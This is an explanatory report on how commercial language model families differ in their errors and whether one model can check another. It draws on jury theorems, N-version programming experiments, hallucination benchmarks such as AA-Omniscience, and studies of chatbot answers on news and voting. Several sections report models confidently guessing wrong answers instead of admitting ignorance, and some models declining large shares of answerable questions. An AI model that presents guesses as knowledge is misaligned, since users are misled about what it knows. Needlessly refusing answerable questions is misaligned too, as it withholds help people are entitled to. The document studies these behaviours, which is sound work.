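# How Commercial Language Model Families Differ in Their Failures, and Whether One Can Check Another

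## Model families, their errors, and what an independent check would be

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. A handful of companies sell access to the strongest ones: OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok), and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models share its name. All of these models make mistakes, and a common precaution is to have one model check another's answer. How useful this is depends on whether the second model would have made the same mistake.

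A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, usually with training data and methods in common. According to Google's EU-mandated *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), all later models in the Gemini 3 Pro family, including Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, build on Gemini 3 Pro. Using one of these models to check another is a within-family check, while a cross-family check uses models from different developers.

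### Four layers where a failure can start

The product a user calls "Claude" or "Gemini" has four layers, and a wrong answer can start in any of them. The bottom layer is the base model, which the developer makes by pretraining a network to predict an enormous collection of text. Most of the model's information, right or wrong, comes from that collection. Google lists public web documents, code, images, audio and video as training data for Gemini 3 Pro. The data stops at January 2025, but the model went on sale in Europe that November, so the base model has no information about the months between.

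Later training strongly influences whether a model admits ignorance, gives way when a user pushes back, or refuses a request. Google says it uses instruction examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good outputs) and data on which answers people prefer at this stage. A model may have learned the right fact in earlier training and still fail because of this later training.

The next layer is the model's settings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* describes "thinking levels", which change how much the model reasons before it answers, trading quality against cost and speed. The outermost layer is the product around the model: web search, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's text), the handling of earlier conversation, and safeguards.

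Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, show how much the layers around a model matter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. It also added a system prompt line capping most final answers at 100 words, which lowered the score on one of its evaluations by 3%. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

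Safeguards can change which model answers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 as one underlying model under two names. When Fable's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and it tells users when it happens. The rate can be much higher on particular tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on one programming benchmark, and also reports that professional testers could not readily tell which model they were testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the same split into two configurations.

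The layer where a mistake originates also affects whether a rival model is likely to repeat it. Google's models don't share a caching bug at Anthropic, but every base model on the market may well have learned a falsehood that thousands of web pages repeat.

### What rival developers share

One source of overlap in the companies' training data is the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both list Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, while Google uses its own crawlers. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much the collections overlap. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an August review of the European disclosures by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found that most providers declare Common Crawl without giving the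 version, and that none names the websites it crawls. AIAL also keeps a running table of grades, *GPAI Training Transparency*, in which it gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ for transparency and the one for Claude Opus 5 a C.

Models also learn from text that other models wrote. Google uses Gemini 3 models to generate some of the family's training data, so mistakes can pass from one Gemini model to the next. Text also passes between companies, though less openly. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to "distill" Claude, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers, and web crawls pick up chatbot text that people have posted online. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, gives two possible reasons besides shared data why rival models make similar errors. Training on human feedback may push models toward similar habits, and nearly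 all of them use the same basic network design, the transformer.

Much of what goes into each model family is still separate. Google trains on its users' chats with Gemini, private datasets that it does not name, and material from its workforce. Rival companies make their own choices about later training, system prompts and safeguards. So there is no reason to expect two families to fail either identically or independently.

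### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about juries that is the classic account of why independence matters so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern form, in which a group decides a question with two possible answers by majority vote. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a group of three is right 78% of the time and a group of nine 90%.

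Voters are independent, in the strict sense used here, if learning that one got the question wrong leaves the odds on every other voter unchanged. Voters who never talk to each other usually still aren't independent, because something else may have influenced them all. A convincing liar in the witness box misleads every juror who hears the testimony, even if the jurors vote by secret ballot. Shared evidence, concepts and methods all work in this way, and for language models the training text is an obvious candidate for such an influence.

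Considering the misleading cases separately is not enough to rescue the jury theorem. In trials with a convincing liar, the jurors' errors may be independent, but each juror is now more likely to be wrong than right, so adding jurors makes a wrong majority verdict more likely. The same reasoning applies to panels of language models. Kohli (2026) argues in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that the effective number of votes on such panels can fall far below the number of models.

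### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the whole system fails shrinks roughly as the Nth power of the chance that one version fails. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment designed to test whether the versions do fail independently.

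Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs for a small anti-missile system, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every program so that the screening would not remove shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

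Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in the software engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026). The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the threshold of 2.33 for rejecting independence at the 99% level.

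Having the programmers work at different universities did little to prevent shared faults, since all the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not at the task's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

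Knight and Leveson's experiment covered only short programs for a single application. It showed that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory promises, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the work anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

Forty years later Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, tools in which a language model writes and tests code largely by itself. They made 69 attempts with different combinations of five such tools, 23 models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among others) and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs,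 compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual cause was that programs computed the circle passing through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and found an average of 131 failures per trio, down from 387 for a single program. Much of the reduction came from sound programs outvoting one very bad one, which accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. A little under a third of the trios failed at all. Those trios averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. These nearly equal counts are almost certainly due to the circle mistake, which a majority vote cannot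 remove when two of the three programs make it.

### Two checkers

Two checkers cannot produce a majority in a disagreement, but the disagreement can still serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson mention two systems that responded when their programs' outputs differed. The Airbus A310's wing flap control system disconnected, and a Swedish railway system turned the signals red. Such systems cannot detect an error when both programs are wrong in the same way.

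Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability of that case for two models that each judge whether a claim is true. Let p1 and p2 be the models' error rates and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. Then:

both wrong = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

Chance alone would produce an overlap of p1·p2, and correlation adds the rest. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and model B on 5%. The overlap from chance is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The two square roots are 0.30 and about 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds roughly 2 percentage points, and both models are wrong on about 2.5% of questions. This overlap cannot exceed 5%, because the models cannot both be wrong more often than B is. It reaches 5% at a correlation of about 0.69, the maximum for these error rates, because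 a correlation of 1 would require equal error rates.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Share of A's errors that B contradicts | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% | 2.7% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50% | 5.3% |

At the maximum, agreement provides no reassurance, because an answer that both models accept is wrong 5.3% of the time, slightly more often than an answer from B alone. Agreement is somewhat more reassuring when a question has many possible answers, since two models can both be wrong and still disagree.

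A checker should have a low error rate as well as a low correlation with the model it checks. If model B were wrong on 25% of questions but independent of A, both would be wrong on 2.5%, the same as for the 5% checker with a correlation of 0.3. But B would raise more false alarms, and the two models would disagree on 30% of questions instead of 10%. Gorbett and colleagues also warn that a more diverse checker may have a higher error rate, so the sum need not fall.

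### Answering afresh and reviewing

A user can consult a second model in two quite different ways. The user can ask it the original question without showing it the earlier answer and then compare the two answers, or show it the earlier answer and ask whether it is right.

The theory above fits the fresh answer best. Nothing passes directly from one model to the other, so any correlation must come from what they already had in common. If the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Fresh answers are also of little use for long work such as a legal brief, because no two attempts would match closely enough to compare.

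A reviewer can follow the steps of an answer, look up a citation or test a piece of code, and so catch an error that it might have made itself if it had started from nothing. But the answer under review also influences the verdict, which undermines the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once votes affect one another, allowing for their common causes no longer makes them independent. Gorbett and colleagues, whose models judge fixed claims separately, likewise caution that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. A reviewer's quality should be measured by both the share of wrong answers it lets through and the share of right answers it rejects, because a model that approves everything rejects no right answers but also catches no wrong ones.

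Several human and automated code reviews missed the Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and it was released. Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty change again, this time with the related code as context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is weak evidence, but in this case the model that caught the error was a newer one from the same family rather than a rival's.

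## Answering or admitting ignorance: a knowledge test of rival models

When a model doesn't know a fact, it can say so or guess. If it says so, the user knows to look elsewhere, but a wrong guess usually reads just like a right answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do each. The results have differed widely between model families and from one release to the next.

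### The questions and the three measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. It rewrote or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document, and tried the rest on models from many developers to make sure they were hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

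The models answer without web search. The prompt tells them to be clear about it if they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model, originally Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each reply. For the coal question "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three measures are:

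accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Most knowledge tests report only accuracy, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Jackson and colleagues, citing earlier work, blame this for much of the guessing, since developers train their models to do well on such tests. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess with probability q of being right gains q − (1 − q) points on average, which is positive only if q is above one half. With a penalty of k points, the break-even probability is k/(1 + k), so the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest as an alternative would make guessing worthwhile whenever q is above one third. The prompt doesn't mention a penalty or a threshold, so how cautiously each model answers depends on its training.

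### Equal knowledge, unequal guessing

xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were both right on 39% of the questions in the first results. Of the questions it did not get right, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%. Per hundred questions, that is about 39 wrong answers from Grok 4 and 49 from GPT-5, which puts Grok 4's net score close to zero and GPT-5's around −10. A test of accuracy alone would have called them equal.

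The same arithmetic gives a breakdown for other models of the time. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released shortly after the test, come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
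| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 44% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't know, which is different from the chance that a given answer is wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of the five, yet most of the answers it gave were wrong, because it had so little of the knowledge that the questions call for. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate and the most trustworthy answers, though it almost never told the user that a question was beyond it. The last column shows how far a user can trust an answer to a question as hard as these.

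A low hallucination rate on its own is also easy to achieve. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that net score would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the first ranking. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models have higher accuracy but do not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

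### Thirteen months of rankings

The leaders changed several times between the launch and December 2026.

| Date | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% | Gemini 3 Pro, 53% | Gemini 3 Pro, 13 |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20, 17% | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 |
| August 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Claude Fable 5, 65% | Claude Fable 5, 43 |
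| September 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| December 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, 4% | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |

Claude models began with a reputation for caution. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gave them the three lowest hallucination rates, with Haiku lowest and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 next at 48%. They also often declined to answer in the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models that year. By April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking put a version of Grok 4.20 at 17%, down from 64% for Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, but its net score was only 20. That implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 86%, so it was still guessing about as freely as GPT-5 had.

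The change between Gemini versions is the best evidence here of where guessing comes from. In early 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 55%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score of 33 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 49%, down from Gemini 3 Pro's 88%. The newer model builds on the older one, and its knowledge hardly changed while its guessing fell by almost half. We would expect this if later training largely determines whether a model admits ignorance.

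Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when unsure than Opus 4.8 had, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured hallucination rates of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.1, which was released in September. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its accuracy was 1.8 points higher than Fable 5's, but its share of wrong answers also rose by about 1.8 points, so its net score did not change. Ten months after Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates in the ranking, Anthropic's most accurate model was guessing more readily than Grok 4 had when the benchmark launched. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking for September, GPT-6 Astra's net score was one point higher than Fable 5.1's because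 it gave fewer wrong answers, although it was less accurate.

The December figures come from a different set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones, added new ones and switched to a new grading model. It warns that scores are not directly comparable with the first version. Most models score lower on the new set, so the change probably doesn't explain Fable 5.2's high marks, but the difference between 43 and 67 cannot be taken as a measure of progress. Even before the new version, Fable 5's net score rose from 40 in June to 43 in August, which may be due to a grading update that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in early August.

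### How often the leader is wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of the questions. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from roughly 51% to 63%.

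Artificial Analysis also published the hallucination rate for Fable 5.1, so the method can be checked on that model. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly and missed the other 32.8%. Multiplying 32.8% by the published hallucination rate of 72.6% gives 23.8% wrong answers. Subtracting 23.8 from 67.2 gives 43.4, in line with the published net score of 43. Anthropic's fallback to other Claude models complicates all the Fable scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Fable 5, it recorded this fallback in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions.

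Fable 5.2 therefore leads the ranking even though it still guesses on most of what it doesn't know. It has much less left to guess about, and of its answers that were either right or wrong, only about 13% were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. Its net score was at most 64, the score of the third-placed entry, so its accuracy was at most about 66%.

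Which of the two is the better source depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. If Gemini 4 Carbon were right on 60% of the questions, it would overtake Fable 5.2 once a wrong answer did about twice as much harm as a right answer did good. A wrong drug dose could easily do that much harm, though a wrong answer in a pub quiz might not.

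### An Arctic test with the right answer removed

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested abstention more directly in October. They used language models to draw 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic, each with one right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering." In a second version of every question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Eight models answered each version three times at high reasoning effort.

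The last column below is an approximation derived from the study's overall accuracy scores, which count right answers in the first version and abstentions in the second. The study does not report these figures itself.

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |
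| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |

OpenAI made both the most cautious model, Astra, and the least cautious, the two 5.6 models, which rarely or never abstained. Someone who had tried only Astra or only the 5.6 models would have misjudged how readily OpenAI's models admit ignorance.

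Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Fable 5.1 and Astra after correction for testing eight models. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol picked the right answer about 57% of the time when it was available. When it was removed, Sol abstained 2% of the time and chose a false answer the other 98%. If Sol had really known those answers, it could have noticed that none of the options matched. It may have been choosing the most plausible option all along, or it may treat a multiple-choice question as requiring a choice, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It does show that a model's abstention rate is a poor guide to whether it abstains when it should.

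Astra and Sonnet 5 both abstained often, even when the right answer was available. When Astra did answer, it was right about nine times in ten, so it seems to have abstained on the questions it was more likely to get wrong. Sonnet 5 declined almost half the questions, but its answers were no more accurate than those of the Gemini models, which declined hardly any. When no true answer was available, even Astra chose a false one about a quarter of the time.

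No Arctic scientist checked the questions, and Wilcox and colleagues don't know how many of the supposedly right answers are wrong. They also used a single prompt, which matters because the same models abstained much less often on AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.1 abstained on 36% of the answerable Arctic questions but left under 7% of the AA-Omniscience questions unattempted. For Opus 5, the figures were 41% and about 12%. The models may have abstained more on the Arctic questions because they were explicitly given that option or because the subject was harder.

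### The price of silence

Abstaining can prevent errors. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to briefly describe randomly chosen people, companies, paintings and other subjects from the database Wikidata, and to include three specific facts about each. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave a description that fitted the subject in 38.8% of cases. Llama declined 31% of the questions and gave a description that did not fit in 30%, while Gemma declined under 3% and gave one that did not fit in 59%. Nearly all of Llama's abstentions seem to have replaced errors.

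Among the large commercial models, declining more questions often did less to improve the answers given. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 2%. Yet when they did answer, their descriptions failed to fit the subject about equally often (13% for Sonnet, 14% for Gemini), and Sonnet got wrong or omitted more of the specific facts (33% against 27%). GPT-5 mini declined half the questions and GPT-5 only 10%, but about the same share of their descriptions failed to fit. GPT-5 ranked first on Robertson and colleagues' main accuracy score with 65.6%, against 49.6% for GPT-5 mini and 46.2% for Sonnet 4, even though an abstention earned a third of the marks for a perfect answer.

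The grading was automatic, and its check of whether a description fits the subject agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, so small gaps between models mean little, but the gap between declining 2% and 49% of questions is large. A model that declines half the questions, used as a second opinion, leaves half the first model's answers unchecked, and on this evidence a refusal to answer doesn't indicate that the first answer was wrong.

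### What a family's reputation is worth

In November 2025, a user who wanted a model that admits ignorance had good reason to choose Claude and avoid Gemini. Grok had taken the lead by April 2026. By December 2026, the two best-known Gemini 4 models from that autumn had hallucination rates of about 4%, while the leading Claude model's rate was above 50%. The test version had changed, which makes the size of the reversal between Claude and Gemini uncertain, but the change is very unlikely to have caused it, since both families faced the same new questions.

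A reputation based on tests like these seems to last a few months, or until the developer's next release. It also applies to individual models. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini differed fivefold in how often they declined to answer, and the 5.6 models and Astra were at opposite ends of the Arctic table. Results also vary by subject. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science.

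The rankings can help a user interpret a particular model's replies. When a model almost always answers, the fact that it answered doesn't show how sure it is. When a model often abstains, its answers deserve extra trust only if its abstentions fall on the questions it would have got wrong, as Astra's mostly did and Sonnet 5's mostly did not. None of these tests compares which questions the models miss, so two models with identical scores might guess wrongly on the same questions or on entirely different ones.

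## The same news and civic questions put to rival chatbots

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall without looking anything up. Consumer chatbots can usually search the web as well, so their answers depend on which pages they find and how they use them. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 asked several of these products the same questions about news, public services or voting. Some errors were specific to one product, while others appeared in nearly all of them.

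### Twenty-two broadcasters and four assistants

The broadest of the three is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters worked in 14 languages and began each question by asking the assistant to use their own reporting where possible. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added a slant that was not in its source.

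They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. If smaller faults count too, the figure is 81%. The last column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant issues, none of them in sourcing |
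|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Gemini's poor result comes almost entirely from its sourcing. The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of each one's answers. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% credited a source wrongly or in a way nobody could verify. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini gave a breakdown "according to CBC News" with five links, none of them to CBC.

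BBC/EBU suggests that asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting may have caused this, with Gemini crediting the broadcaster without actually using its reporting. If so, the 72% partly reflects how the broadcasters phrased their questions, and ordinary users would see the fault less often. A second chatbot is little help in catching it, because a claim can be true without coming from CBC, so opening the link is a better check.

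The factual errors are more relevant to cross-checking, and the chatbots shared some of them. In late May 2025 the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini and Copilot who the Pope was. Both answered Francis, who had died in April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. A Dutch reader who checked Gemini against Copilot would have found that they agreed. ChatGPT made the same mistake in Swedish. Only Gemini, however, seems to have denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. In answers to both Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters, it called this a misunderstanding, although two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

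BBC/EBU did not publish how often two assistants failed on the same question, but the results for individual questions suggest that it happened more often than chance would predict. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If two assistants each failed at these rates, independently of one another on any given question, both would fail on the earthquake question 22% of the time and on the World Cup question about 1% of the time, an average of 11%. Calculating from their average failure rate of 28% would put joint failures at only 8%. Some questions are harder for everyone, which is how Knight and Leveson explained the shared faults in their students' programs.

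The study followed an earlier one by the BBC alone, which allows a rough comparison over six months. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Gemini's rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

The near-tie on accuracy may not have lasted. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o and Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since replaced. In 2026 the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Forum AI counted small errors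 as well as serious ones, so these figures are not comparable with the broadcasters', but the gaps between products are far wider than the broadcasters found.

### The same question every day for ten weeks

Because a single answer may be unusually good or bad, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the replies with answers they had prepared and scored the replies on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (which includes balance and not spreading misinformation).

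The chatbots were reliable on many of the questions, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive ones. However, they sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several also presented one nation's rules as if they applied to the whole UK, when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. This kind of error is hard to catch because the answer is correct for one nation, and a second chatbot that makes the same simplification will confirm it.

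In the report, answers could also change from one day to the next, and one model failed to give a coherent answer. This complicates any comparison based on asking each product once, because ChatGPT's answer on Sunday might differ from its own answer on Monday as well as from Gemini's. Asking the same product again can expose an unstable error without using a rival. A rival is more useful for catching errors that the first product repeats every time, provided the rival doesn't make them too.

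### Voting rules before the midterms

A voter who trusts a chatbot's wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of seven products before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Three were Google's (Gemini and two features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode), and the others were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity. The researchers asked about 63 close races, using questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

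In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Errors in 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were outdated or wrong about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven products answered equally many questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors, and Gardner concludes that the choice of platform matters more than the choice of question. She doesn't say in the announcement who graded the answers or how many the sample contained. She reports a separate rate for each product, so her figures don't show whether Claude and Copilot were wrong about the same things.

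McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. For example, someone in Michigan's 4th congressional district who relied on Claude's dates would have expected more time to register than the state allows. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), repeats this example. Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through the API, the interface developers use to send requests directly to a model, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

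Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. The company also told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its own website to improve responses to people who ask for voting advice, and such a change does not affect API users. (In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots, including Claude, had first declined to list candidates and then done so.) But there is separate evidence that the API does not explain most of the gap. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026 they asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, with web search on. A language model flagged possible problems, and seven analysts then graded the answers against official sources.

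| Model | Accurate and complete answers in English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% |

All the models except Meta's were tested through an API, which left out safeguards built into the consumer apps. Those missing safeguards could explain Claude's 25-point deficit to GPT-5.5 only if they mattered much more for Claude than for ChatGPT. A likelier reason is that de la Fuente and colleagues tested each company's free default model, and Sonnet 4.6 is not one of Anthropic's strongest. The table therefore ranks the free models that many voters use and is weak evidence about the best model each company sells.

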